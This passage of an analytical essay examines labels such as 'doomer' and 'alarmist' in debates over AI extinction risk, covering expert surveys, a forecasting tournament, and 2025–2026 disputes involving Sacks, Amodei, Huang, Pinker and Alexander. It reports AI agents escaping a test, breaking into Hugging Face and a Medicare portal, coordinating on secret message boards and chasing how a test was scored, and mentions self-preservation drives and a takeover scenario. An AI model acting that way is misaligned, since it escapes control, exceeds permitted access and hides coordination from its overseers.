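Williams thinks extinction is likely, but only if governments and companies do nothing to slow AI down, which implies that slowing it would reduce the risk. Yampolskiy comes closest to fatalism. He argues that controlling a superintelligence for ever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. Someone who believes this can still ask people not to build a superintelligence, though Yampolskiy's figure of 99.99% suggests he has little hope that they will listen.

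### The split between AI ethics and AI safety

The March 2023 letter calling for a pause also drew criticism from researchers who were themselves trying to reduce harm from AI. They objected that it dwelt on speculative dangers and neglected the damage the industry was already causing. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas 2024, first posted December 2023) traces this quarrel between "AI ethics" and "AI safety" partly to the two groups' academic origins. The ethics researchers came from work on biased algorithms and from the social study of science. The safety researchers drew on older problems in control theory, and many belonged to a community devoted to preventing extinction. The groups seldom met, so they often misunderstood each other.

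Both sides used dismissive language. Safety researchers complained that their critics called their concerns fearmongering, alarmism or a kind of religion instead of giving a worked-out argument. Ethics researchers complained that the other side treated discrimination as a "pet issue" and ignored their expertise. Bristow and colleagues give examples of these insults but don't count them, so it is hard to tell how common they were.

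The names of the two camps are also misleading. "Near-term" is a poor description of discrimination, which will be around for a long time. The label can also imply that people who study discrimination are short-sighted. Using "safety" only for extinction implies that a wrongful arrest caused by a biased algorithm is not a safety problem for the person arrested.

Bristow and colleagues accept that the groups differ, especially over whether AI could escape human control. But both groups want stronger regulation, do not trust technology companies to regulate themselves, and support many of the same proposals. People within each group disagree about other matters, such as whether companies should release their models openly and whether intelligence is measurable. The paper lists nine such questions. Even if each had only two answers, there would be 512 combinations, and two camps could describe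 only two of them. People may still favour a few of these combinations, but only a survey can show whether they do.

The paper also explains why sorting people into two groups can make a conflict worse. A researcher on discrimination might also think that future AI could escape control. Her colleagues may listen to her about this when they would ignore a safety researcher, because they trust her on other subjects. Political scientists call such a person a "surprising validator". If she has to choose a camp, both sides lose someone who could explain each to the other. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from research on other conflicts, and Bristow and colleagues did not measure the effect among AI researchers.

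In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) continues the quarrel, complaining that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out the harms of data centres and AI weapons, while executives get rich. Bristow and colleagues agree that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products seem powerful and attracting investors and recruits, but this doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Their paper recommends that researchers measure whether one worry draws attention from another.

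### What surveys of experts show

The number of doomers depends on how high an estimate of the risk makes someone a doomer. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Given that mean, at most a third of the researchers can have answered 50% or higher. If giving a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance is enough, roughly 40% of the respondents were doomers, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). People who attended a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a median of about 50%, but worried people were presumably more likely to attend.

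Severin Field, who thought online debate had begun to "turn tribal", ran a survey to learn which beliefs go together. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and about ten were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that funded the survey.

Field found two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. He calls this the "controllable tool" view. Other people tended to think both that advanced AIs would develop a drive to preserve themselves and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. He calls this the "uncontrollable agent" view.

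These clusters overlap a good deal. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both statements, one from each cluster. The two views are consistent, since people can exaggerate a real danger, but respondents who hold both are hard to place in either camp.

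Field also asked respondents about "instrumental convergence", the tendency of an intelligent system to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever its main goal is. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. "Scalable oversight" means ways of supervising AIs that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

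The evidence that reading the research makes people worry is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry may also lead people to read the research, rather than the other way around. Field gave each respondent a short passage to read, in some cases from Bill Joy's 2000 essay, and their opinions hardly changed.

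A larger survey found worries spread across many subjects. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the experts chose them. Concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%) came next. Random picks would have given each risk about 12.5%. The experts do not appear to form two blocs, each with one overriding fear. They could still form looser clusters, because the totals don't show which risks were chosen together.

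### Eight weeks of argument

If sceptics are merely unfamiliar with the arguments, a long discussion should change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried one in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, as they describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The participants read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

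| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the discussions | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after the discussions | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI that beats humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

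The concerned group's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. By then each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which counts against the idea that sceptics disagree only because they haven't heard them. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in an earlier tournament did not bring specialists and superforecasters much closer either. But the organisers of the 2023 project chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups doesn't show that few people hold views in the middle.

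The two groups started from different reference classes. The sceptics considered how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group considered what happened when a more intelligent species arrived, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory, because they are arguing against the historical record. Another reader agreed, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade forecasters with good track records is a bad sign.

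Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would reduce the disagreement between the groups. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even this would narrow the gap by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for a typical pair. The sceptics expected real demonstrations of danger to change their views more than theory would. By September 2026 Scribner could cite cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so the sceptics might well give different figures today.

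### Causes and forecasts, more than values

In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in what people had already said in public. They used 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Two AI models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, both stated and unstated, and a third merged the results. The models sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

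For extinction, the researchers compared 9,182 pairs of conclusions, each with an optimistic one and a pessimistic one from different speakers. When a pair conflicted, they used the models to look for "root" disagreements, which are those that don't follow from another disagreement.

Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger is greatly exaggerated, are one such pair. LeCun argued that people's own AI assistants would block manipulative AIs, as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and that advances would spread too fast for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy answered, in effect, that permanent safety would require extremely complex software to run without a bug for a century or more, and that there would be no second chance after extinction. Both men regarded extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough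 for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

Across all the conflicting pairs, 40.1% of root disagreements were about causes and 25.7% were about forecasts. Only 11.1% were about values, below the 16.6% expected from how often the speakers relied on value judgements. The share for values could be too low because people often leave their values unstated. The researchers included unstated premises to allow for this, but they relied on AI models to infer them. The speakers were also guests on one technology podcast and may differ from the wider public.

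Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a companion company, said conversations with AI could reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman thought real human contact was preferable, though he did not dispute her measurements. About a third of the disagreements about companions were over values, compared with an expected quarter, but there were too few speakers to rule out chance.

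### A real cluster with the wrong description

The word "doomer" can refer to a real group and still misdescribe its members. Field's survey suggests that people who expect AI to resist human control tend to share other beliefs, so an opponent has some basis for treating them as a group. But the word also implies that they expect the worst and have given up, which may be false.

The forecasters in the concerned group don't fit the description of fatalists. By the end of the project, their median estimate was an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without an existential catastrophe from AI. Six of them had lowered their estimates of the risk during the project, and three of those said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to it.

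Much of the disagreement is about whether people could recover from a failure and how quickly AI will improve, and research can make progress on both questions. The word "doomer" also makes the disagreement sound like one of temperament. Koçak and colleagues worry that disagreements about forecasts may become conflicts of identity and values. Rosenberg and colleagues found one sign that groups matter, which is that people on both sides would treat a change of mind among their own peers as strong evidence. They thought the more likely explanation was that people trust their peers to notice new information, but a label could affect whom someone counts as a peer.

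"Sceptic" was an imperfect description too. One member of the sceptical group objected that they were also concerned about the risk. Another wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% or a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were "too damn high".

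## 2025 and 2026: the labels in government and company statements

Most of the people who called others "doomers" or "decels" in the early 2020s were investors, bloggers and members of online movements. From 2025, senior officials used similar language about AI companies. By September 2026, the US president was calling fears about AI a hoax, contradicting the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, among others.

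### A charge of fear-mongering

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when a company gains influence over the rules meant to restrain it and uses them against its competitors. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a rush of state AI laws that he said was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described himself as optimistic about technology but deeply afraid of what AI was becoming.

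Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later. He pointed out that a California law his company had supported exempted businesses with revenue below $500 million a year. He also said that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. His reply was good but incomplete. The exemption addresses the concern suggested by Andreessen's story of Baptists and bootleggers, that small companies might not be able to afford to comply with a rule. But Sacks had complained about many state laws, and a company can also gain from rules in other ways, for instance if they reassure its customers.

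Calling a warning "fear-mongering" assumes, without argument, that the facts don't justify the fear. Sacks attributed Clark's fear to a commercial motive, and Amodei responded to that accusation. Neither addressed Clark's worry that companies are building systems they do not understand.

### A resignation, an essay and a phone call

In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. On X he accused the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives", and said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Such warnings rested partly on an incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), investigators later found that some 1,200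 agents had coordinated on secret message boards.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay proposing that AI companies slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. Two days later technology shares slumped because investors feared that spending on AI would slow. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4%, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

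That same day Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was giving an interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. The hosts of the podcast behind the summit include Sacks and David Friedberg, the investor who had called fears about jobs "a Luddite idea". President Trump phoned during the interview, and Huang put him on speaker. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump said, and he called the whole thing "a hoax" (Scribner 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). He added that opposition to AI suited people who did not want it to succeed, possibly "political people" or China. Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir," and the crowd applauded (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*).

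At the same event, Huang praised Coxon's "great courage". He said companies should take whistleblowers seriously and should pause or pace their work if they feel they are out of control.

A hoax is a deliberate deception, so to justify the word, Trump would have to show that the people giving the warnings do not believe them. Coxon had just left his job over his warning, and probably gave up a lot of money. He may be mistaken, but it is hard to see him as a hoaxer, and Huang's praise makes little sense if he was one. In his remark about China, Trump also addressed who benefits from the fear rather than whether it is justified. A related and serious argument is that China might overtake the United States if only American companies slowed down. Someone making that argument would need to say how far behind China is and whether it would agree to slow down too.

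Trump later repeated the word "hoax" in writing. He also said existing criminal and civil law could handle concerns about AI. On 19 September he announced an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force.

### Huang's claims, one at a time

Huang gave more interviews over the next ten days. Nvidia is the world's most valuable company because it supplies chips for advanced AI, so a slowdown could cost it a lot of money. That is a reason to check Huang's claims about the danger, but it doesn't make them false. His interest is also mixed, because tighter security against rogue agents would increase demand for chips too, as Hong (2026) points out in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*.

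Huang said on Ezra Klein's podcast that being an "alarmist" did not mean "you're doing a social good" (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*). The word is fair only if the people it describes overstate the danger. Three days earlier, Huang had told CBS there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 (Hong 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). To support this estimate, he would need to explain why no AI system could end the world by then, perhaps because none will be capable enough or because none will have access to the necessary weapons or factories.

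A good argument of that kind could make the probability very low but hardly zero, since no evidence can raise an estimate that starts at exactly zero. Huang presumably meant that the chance was negligible. If so, he may disagree less than their words suggest with Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the risk above 10%, because Hubinger was talking about the next ten years. A person could consistently think extinction almost impossible by 2030 and 10% likely by 2036.

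Huang also told Klein that the doomers' track record was "literally horrible". He could support this with a list of dated predictions and their results, like the list of 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner checked. Some entries would help his case, such as the 2016 prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, now one of the best-known people warning about AI. He said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists well over five years later.

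But the fact that everyone is still alive is weak evidence against most forecasts of extinction. Suppose you think the true risk over the next ten years is equally likely to be 0% or 10%. Humanity is certain to survive those years if the risk is 0%, and 90% likely to if it is 10%, so survival should raise your confidence in the 0% figure only from 50% to about 53%. A forecast of 70%, like the one Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave for three years without regulation or a slowdown, is much easier to test. If you began by thinking 0% and 70% equally likely, surviving three years under those conditions would raise your confidence in the 0% figure to about 77%.

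Optimists have made predictions too. In 2015 Robert Atkinson of ITIF thought that fully autonomous systems were closer to a century away than a decade. The failures of other movements also shouldn't be counted against people who worry about AI. The commentator Andrew Doyle expects many people to dismiss AI warnings as "doom-mongering" because they are tired of climate alarmists, and mentions Guy McPherson, an ecology professor whose claims about the climate included the wrong prediction that there would be no humans left by 2026.

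Huang made his best argument when Klein mentioned Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of catastrophe. Huang said that the estimate was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific. Hinton largely agrees, because he thinks there is too little evidence to calculate a precise probability, and he had called such estimates a "wild guess". In September he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was "not unreasonable", which is consistent with treating such figures as guesses.

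If nobody can measure the probability, though, Huang's 0% is a guess too. There can also be evidence of danger without a reliable number. Investigators have studied how the agents in July got out and what they did next. A sceptic could argue that those findings have little bearing on the risk of extinction, which would be a scientific argument and more useful than pointing out that the 10% is imprecise.

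At a G20 event in September, Huang said that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" instead of "hypothetical, theoretical harm", and compared AI to cars, which became safer as they developed. This policy is reasonable for dangers that appear as many small accidents, because manufacturers can learn from each one, but it works badly for a danger whose first serious instance might leave no chance to learn from it. Waiting for harm can be a mistake even with smaller dangers, as in Bentham's example of refusing to build parapets on a bridge until people had fallen off it.

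Huang told Klein that predictions of doom are also "hurtful" because they might frighten young people out of going to college by making them think AI will take the jobs they are training for. Verdon had given a similar reason for founding e/acc. Researchers could test whether warnings have this effect by asking school-leavers why they did not apply, or by comparing students who had and had not heard the warnings. If warnings do have this effect, people should be careful about how they describe the risk, but that would not show how large the risk is. Huang's example also concerned jobs, not extinction. False reassurance could hurt young people too, for example if it led them to borrow money to train for jobs that then disappeared.

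Huang's weakest claim was about motives. He said on CBS that issuing the warnings "makes no sense to me, so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", and then that he did not know what the motives were. In C. S. Lewis's story of Bulver, the mother does name a motive. At a Goldman Sachs conference earlier that month, Huang had been more specific about cybersecurity, asking, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem". On 28 September Nvidia launched a product for controlling AI agents and said the product could have stopped the Hugging Face break-in. The product may simply be useful, but by Huang's reasoning people should be suspicious of Nvidia too.

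Huang made one checkable claim about motives, that AI companies were asking "to be relieved of the laws we do have". This could be partly true, because an agreement between competitors to slow down might well need an exemption from competition law. But Amodei had also proposed independent safety evaluators, which would add to the companies' obligations. Settling the point would require a list of the existing laws that each of the companies' proposals would weaken.

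Huang's practical position was closer to the alarmists' than his language suggested. He called concerns about AI safety legitimate and told Klein that if labs insist nobody can control their products, "we have to shut the labs down", as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*. Shutting down labs is more drastic than Amodei's slowdown. The two men seem to disagree mainly about whether companies are losing control of their systems, and calling someone an alarmist doesn't help settle that question.

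### Doomsaying as a sales pitch

Many critics on the left also thought the executives had ulterior motives. Lennard asked whether the warnings were hype meant to attract investment, and called talk of extinction "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harms that AI already causes. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms had been growing across party lines. The science writer Philip Ball argued in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had imposed the story of extinction on everyone else by cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand.

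Ball also complained that the panic began with a junior researcher and that journalists hardly asked how he knew. By Bentham's rule, this is a fair objection to someone who offers only authority, but Coxon was partly offering testimony. The credibility of his statement about what people in AI companies believe depends more on whom he worked with than on his rank, and Hubinger, a more senior colleague, confirmed that it was true of himself.

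Although Lennard and Huang were suspicious of the same executives, Huang wanted governments to hold off on new AI laws, while Lennard wanted people to pay more attention to the damage AI companies were already doing.

Scott Alexander, the essayist who described the noncentral fallacy, replied to both kinds of critic in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He argues that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He also argues that the executives were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and said publicly in 2017 that he feared an arms race between AI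 companies. Alexander also thinks that frightening people would be a very stupid way to promote a product.

This is good evidence that Amodei is sincere and that the fear did not begin as marketing. The third point is less certain. Shares did fall after the executives' warnings, as Lennard acknowledges, but companies have sometimes profited from making a product sound dangerously powerful. Alexander's evidence also doesn't address part of Lennard's argument. She explicitly set aside what the executives believe and complained that their warnings draw attention away from other harms, which could be true even if every executive is sincere.

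Others accused the critics of having paid or interested backers. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) says that industry insiders and political groups promoted many of the attacks that followed Coxon's resignation, including the charge that AI safety is a "psyop". He concedes that the other side also has well-funded groups, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. If both sides are well funded, their funding gives a reader little reason to prefer either.

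Some writers directed the doom label at the AI companies. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, uses an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal to argue that the real danger is mundane and that the labs' fixation on "a coming machine god" is making it worse. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, wants governments to intervene because the people in these labs are "far too weird" to be expected to act reasonably. If Newport means that they have ignored ordinary security, he could show it by listing the precautions they skipped. Their weirdness would add nothing to that case, because a conventional company that skipped the same precautions would be just as dangerous.

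### "AI risk deniers" and people in the middle

In 2023 a forum commenter predicted that critics would complain of being called "AI Risk Deniers", but nobody could find an example at the time. A clear example appeared on 14 September 2026, the day of Trump's phone call, when the left-wing magazine *The Nation* used the phrase in the headline of Futrelle's article.

Futrelle compares the summer's incidents to cockroaches, because someone who sees one should expect more. That inference is sensible for undetected break-ins, and more reports followed. Anthropic disclosed four cases and Meta one, and OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also reached RubyGems, an important software repository, though it called their actions "benign". Going from break-ins to extinction requires a much larger inference. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July incident, wrote that it felt like "more than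 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". A critic could respond by listing what the agents would still have needed for a takeover, such as a way to keep running after OpenAI noticed them.

A reader of the headline can't tell which risk the deniers deny. The name fits someone who says AI systems never escape their operators' control, because some have. It fits Huang poorly, since he accepts that they can, and also Ball, who doubts only the extinction scenario. As with "doomer", an opponent can apply the name to someone with a mild opinion and then argue against an extreme one.

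Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is hard to place on either side of this argument, because an opponent could call him a denier for his doubts about superintelligence or a decel for signing the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He has long doubted that the method behind chatbots will lead to human-level intelligence. In 2022 he, Steven Pinker and others argued about this with Alexander and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalls that Marcus and Pinker were more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, an early language model, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. In a March 2023 essay about signing the letter, Marcus wrote that mediocre AI could do great harm if companies used it widely while it was still unreliable.

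In *Some of All Fears* (2026), the commentator Andrew Sharp thought it rational to be anxious about AI but called the ten days of discussion since Coxon's resignation "absurd and irresponsible".

### Pinker and Alexander: who insulted whom

The longest public argument of autumn 2026 began on 20 September, when Scott Alexander objected to Steven Pinker's language and challenged him on X to a public debate. "I think you've done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous," he wrote. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, had been sceptical of AI catastrophe since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Alexander had helped write "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people trust it and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

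Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called formal debates a spectator sport that rewards clever put-downs, and suggested that any bet should be on a checkable prediction instead of an audience vote. He apologised for any accidental offence, but denied having criticised Alexander publicly or called him names. He said he stood by his view that most doomer scenarios were "preposterous", on the principle that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person".

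Alexander accused Pinker not only of name-calling but also of making or passing on claims that people fear AI only because they are male, and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. Readers can check this in Pinker's posts. If he did make or repeat such claims, he broke his own principle, because a person's sex and way of life have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

Pinker's defence that he had never criticised Alexander by name is also weaker than it sounds, because a label applied to a group can insult its members. In a 2023 passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, Pinker wrote that the community worried about AI shares "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements. Alexander is a prominent rationalist, so he could reasonably take this personally.

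The passage also contains an argument. Pinker explained that the bad habit was to build a long chain of abstract reasoning from one dubious assumption after another, which is a real weakness in many forecasts. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 17%. But 17% is not reassuring, and it falls within Hinton's range. At 90% a step the chance is 59%, and it is higher still if there is more than one route to catastrophe. Pinker would therefore need to show that particular steps are unlikely.

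Alexander replied on 6 October. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one for another reason: "I think your public writing on this topic has been dishonorable." In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) promises to answer Pinker's arguments first and then impugn his honour. Pinker published a second answer, which takes most of an hour to read, on 23 November.

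### What they disagreed about

Pinker objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to clever humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. He added that the AI systems best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, much as mental abilities tend to go together in people and animals. He also cited past predictions. In 2022 Marcus had noticed that language models could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds one. Alexander predicted that larger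 models would manage it, Pinker guessed that they would not, and GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. By October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids.

Alexander clearly won on the predictions. But his account does not fully answer Pinker's objection, because even a brilliant machine may have to run slow experiments to learn what a new drug does in the body, which would limit how fast it could gain power. Still, a machine would not need to know everything to be dangerous, since humans wiped out many large animals while knowing very little science.

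They also disagreed about what goals such a machine would have. Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate, and that a machine could be intelligent without having that wish. The usual reply, known as instrumental convergence, is that a machine might seek power as a step towards some other goal. The July incident offers some support for this, since the agents broke into another company's computers without any apparent desire for power. METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

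*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire written as if by the novelist Ayn Rand, lists further disagreements between Alexander and Pinker. Pinker was reassured that AI relies on chips and electricity that people supply. Alexander thought that people would hand over control themselves, as Kaczynski also predicted in the passage that troubled Bill Joy. Evidence about how much companies already let AI systems decide would be more useful on this question than either man's general arguments about intelligence.

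Pinker dismissed estimates of the chance of extinction as "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins. Huang made the same complaint about Hinton's figure. Alexander's own estimates have ranged from one in five to one in three. He gave the higher figure in a 2023 essay explaining why he was less of a doomer than some people. Stating the estimates as numbers makes it easier to see that he expects humanity to survive.

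In his November answer in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) notes that "AI 2027" considered 2027 the most likely year, and that it was about six weeks away. This was the most likely year for very capable AI to arrive, but a reader could easily take it as the year everyone was expected to die. The passage that Pinker quotes from the scenario puts the killings in mid-2030. He does add that the scenario's median dates were later.

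### Where "AI safety" ends and "AI doom" begins

Pinker accepts that AI is dangerous. According to its subtitle, his November answer explains "the difference between AI safety and AI doom", and the subtitle of his first letter includes the phrase "doomerism may be counterproductive". In the quarrel that Bristow and colleagues described, "AI safety" referred to the people who worried about extinction. Pinker uses the term for the concerns he considers reasonable, so "doom" becomes the label for those people.

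The distinction between safety and doom is useful for choosing policies. A company can isolate its agents better even if people disagree about whether AI could cause extinction, but few people would support an international halt to AI development unless they thought the danger was extreme. The distinction is less useful for classifying dangers. The break-in at Hugging Face was an ordinary security failure, and Cotra also saw it as an early form of a takeover. If the same failure would be worse in a more capable system, then safety and doom differ only in degree, and Pinker would have to explain why the failures should stop getting worse before they become catastrophic.

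Robbins thought the two men agreed on a lot. Both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and neither wants to ban it. But the satire mentions that Alexander would accept a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if research on controlling them fails, so the two disagree more about the most capable systems.

The quarrel over tone probably started the exchange. Alexander's challenge drew a reply within a week, with four arguments for him to answer. The quarrel then seems to have slowed the exchange down. Much of Pinker's first letter was about duels, debates and who had insulted whom, and Alexander wrote that he would enjoy reading Pinker's words back to him on a stage and asking "Really? *Really?*" Seven weeks later Pinker used that taunt as the heading of his opening section.

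Robbins complained that after the exchange between Pinker and Alexander, the public could see "a frightened man and a calm man" but had little idea what they were arguing about. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project took about as long as that exchange, and by the end its two groups could at least summarise each other's arguments. Pinker was still making his case on 27 November, in Shermer's podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (2026). Apparently neither man has taken up Pinker's suggestion of betting on a checkable prediction.

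### December 2026

At the end of November Amodei published a second essay on slowing down. According to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he listed five things that AI legislation should include and described steps that Anthropic had taken without waiting for its competitors. One step was to delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

The delay is fairly weak evidence against the charge that Sacks made in 2025. A company that used fear only to hold back its rivals would have little reason to hold itself back, but six weeks is not long, and the AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei's legislative proposals are a better test, because anyone can now compare them with Huang's claim in September that the AI companies wanted relief from existing laws.

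## What experiments show about the effects of labels

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment on the effects of calling someone a "doomer", a "Luddite" or an "alarmist". Psychologists and political scientists have instead tested party names, the phrase "conspiracy theory" and stereotypes of activists, so their results apply only indirectly to arguments about technology.

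The board member's remark about the pharmacist could divide people into camps, put other critics on the defensive, attribute a belief to the believer's character, or replace a reply. Several experiments give good support for the first effect, at least for political parties, because participants moved towards their own side's position. The evidence for the second and third effects is weak. Nobody seems to have tested whether an audience will accept a label as a reply.

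### Party names and a welfare policy

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen reported four studies in which party names outweighed a policy's content. In the first, 48 liberal and 31 conservative students read what looked like a newspaper report about a proposed welfare programme. Some read about a programme at least as generous as any in the United States. It paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added food stamps, medical insurance and two years of college fees. Others read about an unusually harsh programme, which paid $250 a month and ended payments permanently after 18 months.

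The report also gave the parties' positions. In one version, 95% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported the programme, and the other version reversed these figures. The students then rated their own support from 1 to 7.

| Programme and its supporters | Liberals' support | Conservatives' support |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
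| Harsh, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals rated a harsh welfare programme from their own party much higher than a generous one from the other party. Conservatives also favoured their own party's programme, even when it was the generous one and the other party's was harsh. In a second study, liberals who read nothing about the parties rated the generous programme higher, by 4.75 to 3.31, so they could tell the programmes apart and cared about the difference. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as closely as the other students did.

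The students seem to have paid attention to the reports. In the third study, conservatives remembered about ten details of the proposals whether or not they had read the parties' positions. In the fourth, 49 liberals read about a job-training programme and each wrote an editorial on it. Of those whose report didn't mention the parties, 76% wrote in favour of the programme. Of those who read that Democrats opposed it, 71% wrote against it.

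The editorials suggest that this happened because students pictured different programmes after reading the same description. Those who knew that Democrats opposed the programme were more than three times as likely to describe it as harsh, for example as a scheme that would "dump beneficiaries into menial labor". Someone who hears that "doomers" wrote a bill requiring safety tests for AI might similarly picture a ban, though nobody has tested this.

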